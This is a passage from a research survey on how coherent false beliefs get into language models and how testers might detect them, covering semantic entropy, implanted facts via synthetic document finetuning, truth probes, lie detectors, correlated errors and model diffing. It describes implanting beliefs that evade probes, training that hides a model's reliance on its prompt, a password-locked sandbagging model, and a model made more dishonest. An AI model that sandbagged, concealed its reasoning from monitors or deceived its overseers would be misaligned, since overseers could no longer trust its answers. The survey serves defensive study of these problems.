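Tan and colleagues found that larger models make far fewer inconsistent errors, but about as many self-consistent errors, or more. Suppose a small model answers 1,000 questions and makes 300 inconsistent errors and 100 self-consistent ones, while a larger model makes 100 of each. The larger model is more accurate (80% against 60%), but half of its errors are self-consistent, compared with a quarter of the small model's. Testing by repeating questions would therefore miss a larger share of the larger model's errors.

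A self-consistent error is a single error repeated on one question. The definition doesn't cover whether related beliefs have changed to match, so the error could belong to an isolated corruption or to a coherent one.

### Why repeated sampling misses these errors

Semantic entropy is the best-known detector based on repeated sampling. Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues developed it for free-text answers (*Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy*, 2024). It works in three steps.

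1. Ask the model the same question several times. The main experiments used ten answers.
2. Group the answers by meaning. Two answers belong together if each implies the other, so "Paris" and "It's Paris" count as one.
3. Calculate the entropy of the groups, −Σ p ln p, where p is the share of answers in each group.

For example, a model asked what the cancer drug sotorasib targets might sometimes give the right protein variant, KRAS G12C, and sometimes a wrong one, G12D. If six out of ten answers name G12C and four name G12D, the entropy is −0.6 ln 0.6 − 0.4 ln 0.4, or about 0.67. If all ten name the same variant, the entropy is zero.

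The entropy is zero whether the ten answers are all right or all wrong. Farquhar and colleagues built the method to catch arbitrary errors, which change with the random seed, and wrote that it doesn't help when a model's outputs are systematically bad. They call the arbitrary errors confabulations, a word Kim and colleagues later used differently. The method does well at its intended purpose. Across 30 combinations of model and task, it rated a randomly chosen wrong answer as more uncertain than a randomly chosen right one 79% of the time, compared with 69% for an entropy that ignores meaning.

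The detector does worse than chance on self-consistent errors. Althoubi reports that in Tan and colleagues' experiments it scored 46% on these errors and 88% on inconsistent ones. The definition of a self-consistent error more or less guarantees a result like this. If the detector groups the same samples used to classify the error as self-consistent, the error's entropy is zero. No right answer can have a lower entropy, so the detector either ties the two or ranks the right answer as more doubtful. With ties counted as half, it can't score above 50%.

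Popular misconceptions also produce consistent errors. On TruthfulQA, a benchmark of questions that invite such misconceptions, *The Confidence Manifold* (2026) found an average semantic entropy of 0.115 for wrong answers and 0.060 for right ones. Wrong answers varied slightly more in meaning, but semantic entropy ranked a wrong answer above a right one only 58% of the time.

*Diversity-Oriented Fine-Tuning for Uncertainty-Based Hallucination Detection* proposes training models to vary their answers more, so that a model's uncertainty shows up as disagreement between samples. This may help when a model is guessing but happens to make the same guess each time. It seems less likely to help with a settled false belief, because the model isn't uncertain about it.

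Tan and colleagues tested four types of detector, and all four struggled badly with self-consistent errors. Their cross-model probe detected these errors significantly better in three model families. It combines evidence from the activations of the model that gave the answer and those of a second model, the verifier. Different models often make different self-consistent errors, so the verifier may represent an answer as false even when the first model doesn't. But the probe isn't a consistency check on one model, and it depends on the verifier not sharing the mistake.

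### Reasoning makes wrong answers agree more often

Althoubi tested whether reasoning before answering changes how often a model's errors coincide. The test used two sizes of Qwen3, a model whose reasoning can be switched on or off without changing its weights. Each version answered every problem eight times.

The measure is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, picked at random, are the same. If *n* answers are wrong and *nₐ* of them give the particular answer *a*, it is

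Σ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / n(n − 1).

Suppose four of the eight answers are wrong, and three of those are 12 and one is 15. The result is (3 × 2) / (4 × 3), or 50%.

Turning reasoning on raised this probability in all ten comparisons (two model sizes on five benchmarks). For the larger model, it rose from 30% to 49% on a set of mathematics problems and from 61% to 74% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard four-option science questions. The model also got fewer problems wrong with reasoning on, which could have distorted the comparison. But the probability still rose in all nine comparisons that could be restricted to problems where the model made at least two errors both with and without reasoning.

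Reasoning still reduces the model's errors. The share of problems on which fewer than half the answers were right fell from about 37% to 14%. But someone who relies on disagreement between samples will find a smaller proportion of the errors that remain.

Some of this agreement may not reflect belief. Althoubi also summarises Ding (2026), where GPT-4.1 was wrong 48% of the time on GPQA-Diamond even when more than 80% of its samples agreed. When Ding shuffled the order of the options, the accuracy of the majority answer dropped from 50% to 29%, so part of the agreement evidently came from an option's position rather than its content. Like Tan and colleagues' results, these concern single repeated errors, and nobody asked the models related questions to see whether their other answers fitted the error.

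### One model as author and judge

A somewhat broader kind of consistency matters when a model checks its own work, for example by reviewing code it wrote. In *The Consistency Dilemma in LLMs*, Mancoridis and Hitzig (2026) tested whether models apply a concept the same way when producing something as when checking it. In each of their twelve tests, a model produces something with a certain property and then judges whether it has that property. In one test, the model rewrites a multiple-choice question so that "none of the above" becomes correct, and then answers the rewritten question. In another, Gemini 2.5 listed attributes of the six-yard line on a football pitch, such as being clearly marked, and then denied that the line had all of them.

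The tests covered 491 concepts and ten models, including GPT-5.2 and Gemini 3 Pro. The results varied a great deal between models, and the models' accuracy on the benchmark questions that supplied the concepts didn't explain the differences.

Mancoridis and Hitzig then ran a clinical test using a collection of medical mistakes that physicians had confirmed as errors. They measured how often each model reproduced the mistakes connected with each concept. The more self-consistent models reproduced more of the mistakes, after controlling for accuracy on medical exam questions, which averaged 90%. On a scale from 0 (chance agreement) to 1 (perfect agreement), a 0.1 increase in self-consistency went with roughly 12% higher odds of reproducing a mistake.

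Paleka and colleagues found the opposite with forecasters, where the more consistent ones were usually more accurate. The data don't support the conclusion that the consistent models hold coherent false beliefs about medicine. If the models held such beliefs, we would expect each one to make the most mistakes on the concepts it applied most consistently, but within a single model, consistency on a concept didn't predict mistakes on that concept.

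The researchers note that the link may have a more mundane explanation. A model that tends to say yes to whatever it is shown will look consistent on many of these tests and will also approve its own bad answers. The link also became much weaker when they left out one test, in which a model gives a correct answer with incomplete reasoning and then judges it. They compare this to a common failure in triage, where a model gives broadly sensible advice but omits the signs that should send a patient to hospital.

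The result comes from only ten models, with no experimental control, so it is best read as a warning against choosing the more consistent model on the assumption that it is safer. It concerns known mistakes that recur in similar cases and doesn't show a connected group of false beliefs.

### Warnings that don't survive training

The *Negation Neglect* experiments suggest that models can come to believe false claims even when the training text labels them as false. Mayne and colleagues trained models on text containing claims such as Ed Sheeran's Olympic sprint victory, along with repeated warnings that the claims were false. The average rate of belief was only about four percentage points lower with the warnings than the 92.4% measured without them.

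Other labels did no better. A smaller Qwen3.5 model came to believe claims that its documents described as fiction, or as having a 3% chance of being true. Belief was still about 40% when the documents also stated what really happened (Noah Lyles won the race). Putting the denial inside the sentence, as in "Ed Sheeran did not win", worked better. Belief was 0% and 7% for the two claims tested this way.

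To find out why, the researchers trained a model on documents that reported an eruption of Mount Vesuvius in 2015 and called the report false. They first mixed in 150 question-and-answer examples in which the model didn't endorse the claim. The model learned to deny the eruption, and it predicted the documents just as well as a model that believed the eruption had happened. When they removed the examples and continued training, the belief quickly came back. So a model can learn these documents without believing them, but training tends to drift towards belief, for reasons that are still unclear.

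Each model in the main experiments learned one false claim. Mayne and colleagues asked 50 questions about each claim, some of them designed to catch a model that was only parroting, so the models had learned more than one answer to repeat. But each model's false belief was still limited to that claim and the supporting detail in the documents, which the researchers had written on purpose.

Retracted scientific papers, which often stay online with a notice at the top, might be a naturally occurring case. In rough early tests, the same researchers found that some models repeated a retracted paper's findings when asked about the subject, but reported the retraction when asked about the paper. The cause is uncertain because the models may also have been trained on a version without the notice. In any case, these models weren't coherent, so a tester who asked both questions would have noticed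 the problem.

### When a whole outlook shifts

The errors so far have been mostly isolated, but Betley and colleagues (2025) found a wider shift in their work on what they call weird generalization. They trained GPT-4.1 to answer requests for a bird species with obsolete names from Audubon's *Birds of America* (1838). *Homeopathic Learning* (Clarke, Dubiński and colleagues, 2026) recounts that the model then adopted a broad 19th-century persona, although the effect was much weaker in open-weight models.

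A 19th-century outlook is a connected group of claims, and probably a fairly coherent one, since real people once held it. None of these claims were in the training examples, which were only about birds. It is unclear whether the model believed them. *Mass Producing Training Data with Surprising Side Effects* (Ye, Steinhardt and colleagues, 2026) describes the result in one place as a persona, which the model could play without having a corrupted belief, and in another as a belief about what century it is.

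Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, examined this difference, though not with the bird names. They had models play historical characters such as Darwin, and tested claims that are false today but that the character would have accepted, such as that a "luminiferous aether" carries light. A probe measured how far each claim's score moved from that of a typical false statement (0) towards that of a typical true one (1). They also presented the claim as the model's own statement and challenged it ("Are you sure? Many experts disagree."), and asked questions whose answers depended on the claim.

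They compared these characters with emergent misalignment, in which training on narrow harmful material makes a model behave badly on unrelated subjects. Here the material was bad medical advice. The results for Llama 3.3 70B were:

| Training | Shift on the probe | Claim defended when challenged | Claim used in later reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answers written in character | 0.05 | 14% | 35% |
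| A fuller method of character training | 0.12 | 62% | 70% |
| Bad medical advice | 0.28 | 56% | 82% |

Ordinary training in a role changed what the model said and very little else. If training on the bird names worked the same way, the model was mostly playing a role when it expressed a 19th-century outlook. The fuller method changed more than what the model said, and also made it more likely to deny modern facts that people in its character's era would have rejected.

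Training on bad medical advice produced the largest shift on the probe. The claims that shifted most were unrelated to medicine. They denied historical atrocities or praised the people responsible, while neutral falsehoods hardly shifted. A model trained on insecure computer code showed the same pattern. This is the best evidence so far that a group of related false beliefs can shift together without anyone writing them into the training data.

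This still falls short of a coherent corruption. A shift of 0.28 covers only about a quarter of the distance from false to true, and the model gave misaligned answers to only 6% of open-ended questions. Sturgeon and colleagues also tested each claim separately, so we don't know whether the claims were consistent with each other. For example, a model would contradict itself if it denied an atrocity and also praised somebody for carrying it out.

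Beliefs about the self can spread in a similar way. In *Training language models on first-person reactions can instil the beliefs behind them*, Wu, Li and colleagues (2026) trained ten models on short reactions to everyday events, such as a late bus. Each reaction was written from the point of view of someone with a particular belief about themselves, for example that they were incapable. A theory from cognitive therapy predicts that a belief like this also shapes what people remember, how they cope and how they explain events. On questionnaire items about these three things, which the training did not cover, the models chose the reply that matched the trained belief 31% to 41% of the time, up from 17%. Models trained on "incapable" reactions were also three to six times as likely as those trained on the opposite belief to say "I don't know" to factual questions they had previously answered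 correctly.

That is a connected group of beliefs, and the training text almost never named the central one. But the researchers had chosen that belief and written the reactions to express it. Most of the models' replies still expressed some other belief, so a tester who compared them would probably find a mix of beliefs.

Training on wrong answers can also make a model plainly inconsistent. Villegas-Suarez and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-27B on wrong answers about mathematics, trivia, cooking and sports. The model then gave the kind of wrong answer it had learned when asked open questions, but it still assigned more probability to the right answer when the same questions were multiple choice. A tester who didn't know any of the answers could find this conflict by asking each question in both formats.

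Developers may not predict any of these shifts. Ye and colleagues mention a real accident in which business-skills data used to train Claude Opus 4.7 made the model more dishonest. The accident changed the model's honesty rather than its beliefs, but the data looked as harmless as a list of birds. Ye and colleagues also showed machine-learning researchers sets of training data and asked them to predict a side effect. The researchers were right 63% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing, and a leading language model was right 86% of the time.

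## Can a model's internal activity give a coherent false belief away?

Even a perfect probe of a model's beliefs can't expose a falsehood the model sincerely believes, but the model's activations might still help a tester because they may contain more than the belief. A claim trained into a model could carry traces of that training, such as an association with a certain style of document, even if the model now treats the claim as true.

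A tester can check whether the model internally represents the claim as false, which would mean it is repeating the claim without believing it. If the model represents the claim as true, the tester can still look for signs that somebody implanted it. Only the second check could expose a coherent false belief, because the model by definition represents such a belief as true.

### What ordinary truth probes report

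Slocum and colleagues ran the first test on the 24 false facts they had implanted in Llama 3.3 70B with synthetic document finetuning (SDF). They trained a linear probe on 200 labelled statements unrelated to the implants, each of which put something, such as a Colombian airline, into a right or wrong category. They then ran the probe on multiple-choice questions about the implanted facts, once with the false answer filled in and once with the true one. They counted a belief as implanted only when the probe misclassified both, which for the Kansas abortion amendment means scoring "passed" as true and "defeated" as false.

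After SDF, a probe trained on labels from subjects where the researchers knew the answers usually classified the implanted claims in another subject as true and the facts they had displaced as false. The exceptions were the least plausible claims. The model represented the implanted claims much like ordinary truths, and the displaced facts much like ordinary falsehoods.

The same probe also tended to read a false fact as true when the researchers had only put it in the prompt, although prompted models easily gave up such claims when challenged. The probe can therefore read a claim as true even when the model's belief in it is shallow. When the researchers told the models that they had just been trained on something false, the probe's reading fell further for prompted models than for SDF models, which fits the behavioural results.

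There is also some doubt about what such probes measure. *When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (2026) points out that the probes' labels bring in outside information, which makes it harder to treat a probe's output as the model's own belief. Sturgeon and colleagues warn that their truth probes may respond to how coherent or likely a statement is, and a probe that responded to coherence would not help detect a coherent false belief.

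### Searching for a mark that implanted falsehoods share

In a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues looked for any direction in the activations that separates implanted falsehoods from truths. They used SDF to implant 20 false facts and 20 true ones in one smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, and added 20 subjects about which they had implanted nothing. Each of the 60 subjects had both true and false statements.

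1. Set one subject aside.
2. Train a linear probe on the other 59, using the correct labels. Statements that agree with an implanted false fact get the label "false", even though the model may believe them.
3. Test the probe on the subject set aside.
4. Repeat this for the other subjects.

Leaving one subject out matters because a probe trained on the Kansas vote could memorise how the model represents that vote. To succeed on a subject that was not in its training data, the probe has to detect something that implanted falsehoods have in common.

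The other two groups serve as controls. A probe that had only learned to detect recent training on synthetic documents would wrongly classify the 20 implanted truths as false, because they were implanted by the same procedure as the false beliefs. The untouched subjects are used to check that the probe still recognises ordinary knowledge. The probes were highly accurate on both groups.

Linear probes caught most of the implanted false facts, but missed all those about events after the model's training data ended and three of the five about earlier events. Slocum and colleagues conclude that the most plausible implants are "linearly indiscriminable" from genuine knowledge. The result shows only that no direction learned from the other 59 subjects distinguished these implants from genuine knowledge. A more complicated probe, or one trained on many more implants, might do better.

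False beliefs about the later events were the hardest to detect. This makes sense because the model had never read what really happened, so SDF had no earlier belief to displace.

Slocum and colleagues also trained probes without the 20 implanted truths, so that a probe could use either falsity or the traces of synthetic training. These probes caught more of the false facts about earlier events, which shows that SDF leaves traces. But they still often classified two of those facts, and all the facts about later events, as true.

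A tester with a suspect model couldn't copy this method directly. It needs correct labels for 59 subjects, including 19 false facts that the researchers knew about because they had implanted them. The tester could implant known falsehoods in a copy of the model and train a probe on those, but the probe would help only if the unknown corruption had left similar marks. A misconception from ordinary web text might have no distinctive mark, because the model learned many of its true beliefs from the same kind of text.

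### Why a difference doesn't prove disbelief

A model may still believe implanted falsehoods even when a probe separates them from truths. Slocum and colleagues write that "distinguishability does not necessarily imply disbelief" and explain why by analyzing one such probe.

The researchers used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks activations down into many features, some of which people can interpret. They examined the 20 features that contributed most to the probe. As one would hope, these included a feature for conspiracy theories and one for false claims about geography and history. Another responded to hypothetical questions, such as how much helium would lift an elephant, so the model may represent implanted facts partly the way it represents hypotheticals.

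Other features responded to words for what is normal or conventional, and pushed the probe towards "true". Slocum and colleagues attribute this to the training documents, which express surprise much more often than ordinary web text because they tend to present the implanted fact as unexpected but true. The probe may therefore be detecting surprise, which doesn't imply disbelief. For example, someone can remember being surprised to learn that a banana is botanically a berry and still believe it.

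Such a trace could still give a tester evidence of where a claim came from. It is weaker evidence that the claim is false, because developers also use synthetic documents to teach models true things. Slocum and colleagues mention that a very capable model that knew about SDF might also notice the traces and begin to doubt the facts itself.

### A model that believes what its prompt tells it

SDF normally needs a new training run for each false fact. This is inconvenient for researchers who want to test how a model behaves when it believes, for example, that nobody is evaluating it. Sutradhar and Roger tried to train one model that would believe any fact placed in a special tag in its prompt.

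The researchers had a language model write about ten thousand false facts in 31 fields, then generated several hundred documents that took each fact for granted. During training, each document followed a prompt with its own fact in the tag, and the model learned to predict the document. It could predict better by treating whatever was in the tag as true. Some documents had true facts in the tag, so that the model wouldn't learn to treat the tag as a sign of falsehood. They also included ordinary requests with an empty tag, an irrelevant one or none, to keep the model's other behaviour unchanged.

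They tested the result, which they call prompt-conditioned SDF, on facts that were not in the training data. They did not count an answer as belief if the model cited the prompt, even in its reasoning. On simple questions, Qwen3-8B's belief rate was 9% before this training, 65% after training on 100 facts, and 86% after training on 10,000. Between 100 and 10,000 facts, each tenfold increase added about ten percentage points.

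The same language model wrote both the training and test facts, which may have made the test easier. On false claims from two public datasets, the rate was about 16% after 100 training facts and 60% after 4,000. A larger model, Qwen3.6-27B, acted on about 90% of the test facts after training on 1,000 or more facts. But it did so without citing the prompt at most 20% of the time, so it had mostly learned to follow the tag openly.

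### Looking for the word "false"

Sutradhar and Roger used a method called the Jacobian lens to find out whether the model internally represented such facts as false. A language model normally turns its activations into scores for possible next words only at the last layer. The Jacobian lens estimates how activations in a middle layer would affect the last layer, and uses that estimate to translate the middle-layer activations into words. These can include words that never appear in the model's answer.

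At each point in the text, the researchers took the ten words the lens ranked highest and counted how many were on a list of English and Chinese terms such as "false", "wrong" and "mistaken". Unlike a truth probe, this method doesn't need a set of statements labelled true or false. The table shows the average count just after the model read a fact in the tag.

| Model | Fact in the tag | Average count out of ten |
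|---|---|---|
| Original | True | 0.007 |
| Original | False | 0.534 |
| SDF on one fact | The false fact it was trained on | 0.006 |
| SDF on one fact | False facts from other SDF models | 0.324 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | True | 0.010 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | False | 0.013 |

The original model reacted to false facts but hardly at all to true ones. A model trained on a single false fact still reacted to other falsehoods, but it reacted to its own as the original model did to a truth. The prompt-conditioned model reacted almost identically to true and false facts in the tag. A tester using the lens would therefore have found no sign of either corruption.

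A low count could also mean that training had changed how the model represents falsity, so that a lens fitted to the original model no longer detected it. Sutradhar and Roger fitted a new lens to each trained model and got the same results. But they also found that training had made the models less likely to register falsehoods in general. For simple false statements placed in the prompt *without* the tag, the average count was 1.74 in the original model and between 0.31 and 0.34 in the trained ones. The low counts may therefore partly reflect a general loss of scepticism towards the prompt.

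They then compared the lens with behaviour by telling each model twice that a fact was wrong. The original model maintained the false fact in 0.6% of conversations and the prompt-conditioned model in 47%, so the prompt-conditioned model believed more by both measures. Within that model, however, a fact's reading on the lens was almost uncorrelated with how often the model maintained it (a correlation of 0.03).

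Consistency checks might catch some corruptions that the lens misses. In a side experiment, Sutradhar and Roger found that most of their single-fact SDF models couldn't support an internally consistent description of the false world.

### Telling real things from invented ones

Another test can reveal damage elsewhere in the model. Sutradhar and Roger, who took the test from earlier work by Nutter and colleagues, ask the model whether a named thing is real or fictional, begin its answer with "It is", and compare the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" as the next word. This measures the model's output rather than its activations, but like the probes it can detect a side effect of implantation without any question about the implanted claim.

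The researchers paired 24 invented things with real ones of the same type, such as the invented mineral orrenite with olivine. A model's "reality separation" is its average probability of "real" for the real things minus its average for the invented ones. The figures for single-fact SDF are averages over 25 models, each trained on a different false fact.

| Model | Real things | Invented things | Separation |
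|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 0.946 | 0.008 | 0.938 |
| SDF on one fact | 0.963 | 0.343 | 0.620 |
| Prompt-conditioned SDF | 0.958 | 0.116 | 0.842 |

Training on one false fact made the models much more likely to accept invented things as real, but it didn't make them doubt real things. They still recognised famous fiction such as Hogwarts fairly well, with a separation of 0.925 compared with 0.992 for the original model. The models may accept unfamiliar inventions because the training documents describe nonexistent things in confident language, from which the models learn that an unfamiliar name probably belongs to something real. The smaller probing study of SDF found a similar blurring between true and false statements in general.

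This gives a tester a possible warning sign that doesn't depend on knowing the implanted subject. The tester makes up the names, so each one is an anchor. But a poor score doesn't show which belief is false, or even that any is, since other training might have the same effect. A good score isn't much reassurance either, because the prompt-conditioned model scored better than models trained on just one fact, even though it was trained on about a thousand, most of them false.

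### Training against the measure

To stop the model from citing its prompt, Sutradhar and Roger trained it further with reinforcement learning, in which a model tries out answers and the rewarded ones become more likely. Another language model checked each answer, including the reasoning, and gave a reward only if the answer treated the fact as true without mentioning the tag. The belief rate rose, and on some tests it matched that of models trained on the single fact.

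But that reward nearly matches the definition of the belief rate. The model could have earned it by coming to believe the facts more deeply or by learning not to mention where they came from, and either would raise the belief rate. Before the training, a model that wrote "the provided facts state" revealed that it was following an instruction. After the training, the absence of such a phrase is much weaker evidence of belief.

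Some of their early attempts went wrong. In one version, 17% of the answers that earned the reward did not express genuine belief. In another run, the model almost entirely stopped writing out its reasoning and reached a belief rate of 100%.

Sutradhar and Roger turned to the Jacobian lens partly because the reward didn't depend on it. After the reinforcement learning, the lens still showed few signs of falsity, but it predicted behaviour somewhat better than before, with a correlation of −0.37 between a fact's falsity reading and how often the model maintained it. The lens would lose its independence from the reward if somebody trained a model to produce low readings on it. A truth probe would lose it too if a developer used the probe to decide when a model had become honest and then rewarded the model for satisfying it.

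### What could confirm a reading?

To find out whether a probe or a lens reads beliefs correctly, researchers need to know what the model believes. Smith and colleagues argue that researchers have no independent record of this. Their argument concerns deception detectors, which need examples of models saying what they don't believe, but it applies to any reading of belief. Researchers usually ask a model a neutral question, take the answer as its belief, and assume that it keeps this belief in other contexts. The prompt that apparently convinced Gemini it was Qwen suggests that this assumption can be wrong.

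Implanting a belief doesn't reliably get around the problem, though Smith and colleagues were initially optimistic about it. Synthetic document finetuning (SDF) doesn't always work, and researchers can only find out whether it has by running the same tests they would run on any other model. If they use a probe to confirm that they have implanted a belief, they can't then use that belief to confirm that the probe works.

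The evidence may not settle what a model believes, even in principle. Smith and colleagues attribute a belief to a system to the extent that doing so predicts its behaviour. We can often infer what an animal believes from what it does, because we have a good idea of what it wants. With a language model, we are unsure of both its beliefs and its wants. Several sets of beliefs may also fit the same behaviour. A man who has left his keycard at home might believe that it is on the bed or in a coat pocket, or he might have no belief that specific, and there may be no fact about which of these is true.

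A belief also does not have to correspond to any one pattern in the activations. A chess program can regularly play a certain kind of attack without representing it anywhere, because the program chooses each move by running a new search. If some of a model's beliefs are like this, a probe cannot find them.

Later work has encountered the labelling problem in practice. Hopkins, Khullar and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Tuned Lie Detectors Failed to Generalize*, collected about 200,000 examples and looked for lies by comparing models' answers under pressure with their answers to neutral questions. When GPT-5 reviewed the candidates with full information, about a quarter of the labels changed. The resulting detectors did well on the kinds of lie in their training data but much worse on others. One explanation Hopkins and colleagues consider is that the pressure sometimes changed what the model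 believed, and they accept that if so, "our ground truth is wrong in these cases".

Tests of lie detectors can also leave out sincere errors altogether. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) counts an answer as a model's default belief if the model gives it consistently in five samples, and discards every question where that answer is wrong. This is reasonable for testing whether detectors can recover knowledge that a model contradicts while playing a role. But on the remaining questions, the model's belief is always true, so a probe that tracked truth would get the same score as one that tracked belief, and the test wouldn't show what either does when the model is sincerely wrong.

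Some researchers think they can establish what a model knows well enough to make progress. Wang, Treutlein and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating honesty and lie detection techniques*, studied models that gave false answers in certain situations and offered evidence that the models knew the correct answers. The models answered truthfully once the pressure to lie was gone, and training on unrelated examples of honesty raised the average rate of honest answers from 27% to 52%. The examples didn't contain the missing facts, so the models must already have known them.

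The researchers are less sure about a model trained to do badly at maths unless its prompt contained a password, because it might have believed its wrong answers. When they showed it its own solutions and asked whether these contained falsehoods, it ranked a wrong solution as more doubtful than a right one 87% of the time. They call this significant but not definitive evidence that the model knew its wrong answers were wrong.

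These methods can show that a model knows the truth, but not that it doesn't. If a model still gives a false answer after honesty training, it may sincerely believe the answer, or the training may have failed. Looking inside the model did not settle such cases either. In the same experiments, truth probes detected lies less well than asking the model whether its statement was true.

Without such a record, researchers can still check whether different measures of belief agree. The measures used by Slocum and colleagues broadly agree, since the facts that were easiest to dislodge in conversation were also the ones that ordinary probes were least likely to classify as true. As with Lewis's witnesses, this agreement is stronger evidence if the measures don't all fail for the same reason.

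Smith and colleagues don't think the problem is hopeless. They recommend studying models that act as agents, because a model's actions can contradict what it says. That should help expose a model that is lying, but a model with a coherent false belief that cakes should be baked at 450°F would both recommend that temperature and set the oven to it, so its actions wouldn't contradict its words.

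## Which comparisons with something outside the model can expose the corruption?

A tester can check a model's beliefs against real outcomes. A cake baked at 450°F will burn, even if the model's answers, actions and activations all fit its belief that cakes bake at that temperature. The tester can also compare the model with other models, with an earlier version of the same model, or with evidence of how it was trained or altered.

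### Known answers and real outcomes

The most direct comparison uses anchors, the questions whose true answers the tester already knows. Suppose the corruption affects a fraction f of the questions that somebody can check, and the tester picks n of those questions at random. Each check misses the corruption with probability 1 − f, so all n miss it with probability (1 − f)ⁿ. The chance of finding at least one false answer is therefore

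1 − (1 − f)ⁿ.

| Share of checkable questions affected | 100 checks | 1,000 checks | 3,000 checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | 63% | over 99.9% | over 99.9% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 10% | 63% | 95% |
| 1 in 10,000 | 1% | 10% | 26% |

If the corruption affects a fraction f of the checkable questions, a tester needs about 3/f random checks for a 95% chance of finding an error. A tester who makes 3,000 random checks and finds nothing wrong can be fairly confident that the corruption affects fewer than one checkable question in a thousand.

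Coherence makes a false belief easier to find when the model's answers are compared with an outside source, such as a cookbook. Suppose there are 10,000 checkable questions and 1,000 are checked at random. A corruption that changes one answer has about a 10% chance of being found. A coherent corruption that also changes 39 related answers has a 98% chance. The related answers have to change for the model to pass a consistency check, but each change adds another wrong answer that the comparison can catch.

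The calculation is too optimistic for a model that also makes ordinary mistakes. If the model gets 10% of questions wrong anyway, 3,000 checks will find about 300 ordinary errors and perhaps three that come from the corruption. The tester has to notice that those three share a cause, which an average score won't reveal. *EditRisk-Bench* (Mao, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that malicious edits can reliably cause wrong or unsafe answers while largely preserving general performance.

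Answer keys can be wrong too, and a tester who trusts a faulty key may blame the models for the test's errors. *LLMs and the Madness of Crowds* (2024) examined 160 standard benchmark questions that all 37 tested models had apparently got wrong. On seven questions, at least 36 models chose the same "wrong" answer, and the paper attributes such agreement to flaws in the test.

If the corruption affects only questions that nobody can check, f is zero and random checks will never find an error, however many the tester makes. Some of these questions can be checked later. When the models made the forecasts that Paleka and colleagues collected, nobody could check them, but the answers were known within months. Someone who has to act on a forecast can't wait, though, and a good record on earlier forecasts is reassuring only if the corruption would have affected those too. A false belief about the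 2040s might not affect any forecast for next year.

### Other models

A second model can answer questions for which the tester has no answer key. If the two models disagree, at least one of them is wrong. If they agree, the value of their agreement depends on how often they make the same mistakes.

Different models often make the same mistakes. In *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*, Kim, Garg and colleagues (2025) compared models on two public collections of multiple-choice results. In the first, with 71 models and about 14,000 questions, two models that were both wrong chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong options would have produced 33% agreement. In the second, with 349 models and about 12,000 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%.

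Models from the same developer or with the same architecture shared more errors. More accurate models also shared more errors, even after Kim and colleagues accounted for developer and architecture. Two models from different companies, Google's text-unicorn and Writer's Palmyra X V3, gave the same answer to 99.9% of the questions that both got wrong, although the researchers knew of no public link between them.

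Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025), in *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, measured similarity in a way that allows for accuracy, since two very accurate models will agree most of the time even if their errors are unrelated. Their measure is

(observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement),

where the expected agreement is that of two unrelated models with the same accuracies. Zero means no more agreement than that, and 1 is the maximum. They grouped 130 models by accuracy and compared each with models from other developers in its group. The more capable models made more similar mistakes.

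An invented example shows how much this matters to a tester. Suppose two models each answer 80% of a set of four-option questions correctly.

| | Unrelated errors | Related errors |
|---|---|---|
| Both right | 64% | 72% |
| Both wrong, with the same answer | 1.3% | 7.2% |
| Total agreement | 65.3% | 79.2% |
| Chance that an agreed answer is right | 98% | 91% |

In the last column, both models are wrong on 12% of questions, and they choose the same answer on 60% of those. Their similarity on Goel and colleagues' scale would be 0.40. Agreement still makes an answer more likely to be right, but an agreed answer is more than four times as likely to be wrong as it would be if the errors were unrelated.

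Adding more models doesn't necessarily solve the problem. Most of the models in the two 2025 studies are now old, but *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports the same pattern in a recent test of 15 models. When models got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. At least one model was right on 98.4% of questions, but a majority vote was right on only 84.3%, less than the best single model's 90.5%.

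Those figures suggest a better use for a group of models, which is to investigate every question on which they disagree. The majority was wrong on 15.7% of the questions, but all the models were wrong on only 1.6%. So at least one model disagreed with the majority on about nine-tenths of the questions that the majority got wrong. A tester who investigated every disagreement would catch most of the majority's errors, but would also investigate many questions that the majority got right.

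Having one model grade another has the same weakness. A judge that shares the other model's false belief will mark the false answer as correct. Kim and colleagues found that this led judges to overrate models less accurate than themselves. Goel and colleagues tested nine judges without giving them the right answers, and all nine gave higher marks to models whose mistakes resembled their own, even after adjusting for those models' accuracy.

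A second model is most useful when the cause of the corruption affected only one of the two models. If somebody trains one company's model on documents about very hot ovens, another company's model, which wasn't trained on them, will probably still answer 350°F. A second model is least useful against a misconception that both models learned from the same websites.

### An earlier version of the same model

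Someone who corrupts a model usually starts from one that already works. If the tester has a copy from before the suspect training, any false belief the training added must be among the differences between the two models. Asking both models the same questions will reveal the belief, but only if the questions cover the right subject. *Model diffing* compares the two models' internals and can show which subject to ask about.

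Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025), in *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, used a simple version:

1. Run both models on the same 10,000 pieces of ordinary text, which have nothing to do with the suspect training.
2. Take the activations in a middle layer for the first five tokens of each text. Subtract the earlier model's activations from the later model's, and average the differences over all the texts.
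3. Translate the average differences into words.
4. Add an enlarged copy of a difference to the later model's activations while it answers everyday requests, and see what it writes. Researchers call this steering.

One model had learned false facts about baking from synthetic document finetuning (SDF). The translated words included "culinary". When the researchers steered the model and asked for a joke about a barista and a quantum physicist, it began writing about a cake-baking method instead.

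The researchers tested this on 33 models with unusual training, 20 of which had learned false facts through SDF. They gave the results to an agent based on GPT-5, which could also send five prompts to the two models. It identified the broad purpose of the training for 91% of the models. An agent that could send fifty prompts but had no activation differences identified it for 39%.

For the false-fact models, naming the topic was enough to count as a success. The agent gave a detailed and mostly correct description (at least four points out of five) for only 30% of all the models. So the method is much better at detecting that a model was trained on baking than at identifying which claim about baking is false.

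The earlier copy doesn't have to come from immediately before the suspect training. The agent did about as well when Minder and colleagues compared false-fact models with versions from before chat training, although the differences then also included the effects of that training.

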